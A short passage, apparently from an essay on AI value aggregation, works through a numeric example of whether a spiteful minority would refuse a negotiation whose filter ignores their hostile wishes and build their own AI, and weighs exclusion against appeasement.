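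Finally, people may refuse to take part if the AI will ignore some of what they want. Suppose the spiteful 1% could try to build their own AI, and that the others would own everything if they failed. If the 1% cared only about resources, they would accept 0.01 of the resources in a filtered negotiation unless their chance of success was above 1%. With s = 0.5 and H = 100, they value that deal at 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.99 = −0.485, failure at −0.5 and success at 51, so they would rather try to build their own AI if their chance of success was above about 1 in 3,400. If it was above 2.9%, even an offer of all the resources would not persuade them to join.

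The filter changes what spiteful people's delegates ask for, but not what those people want or what they can do outside the negotiation. Macé and colleagues warn that spite can make agents choose damaging conflict over a peaceful settlement. The commenter on Arbital suggests giving everyone enough influence that they have no incentive to defect, but this would reward spiteful people according to their real power to do damage. The alternative is to exclude their hostile wishes and prepare to stop them if they defect. A filter is easiest to impose on people who have little power of their own and could threaten others only because the designers chose a fallback that let them.
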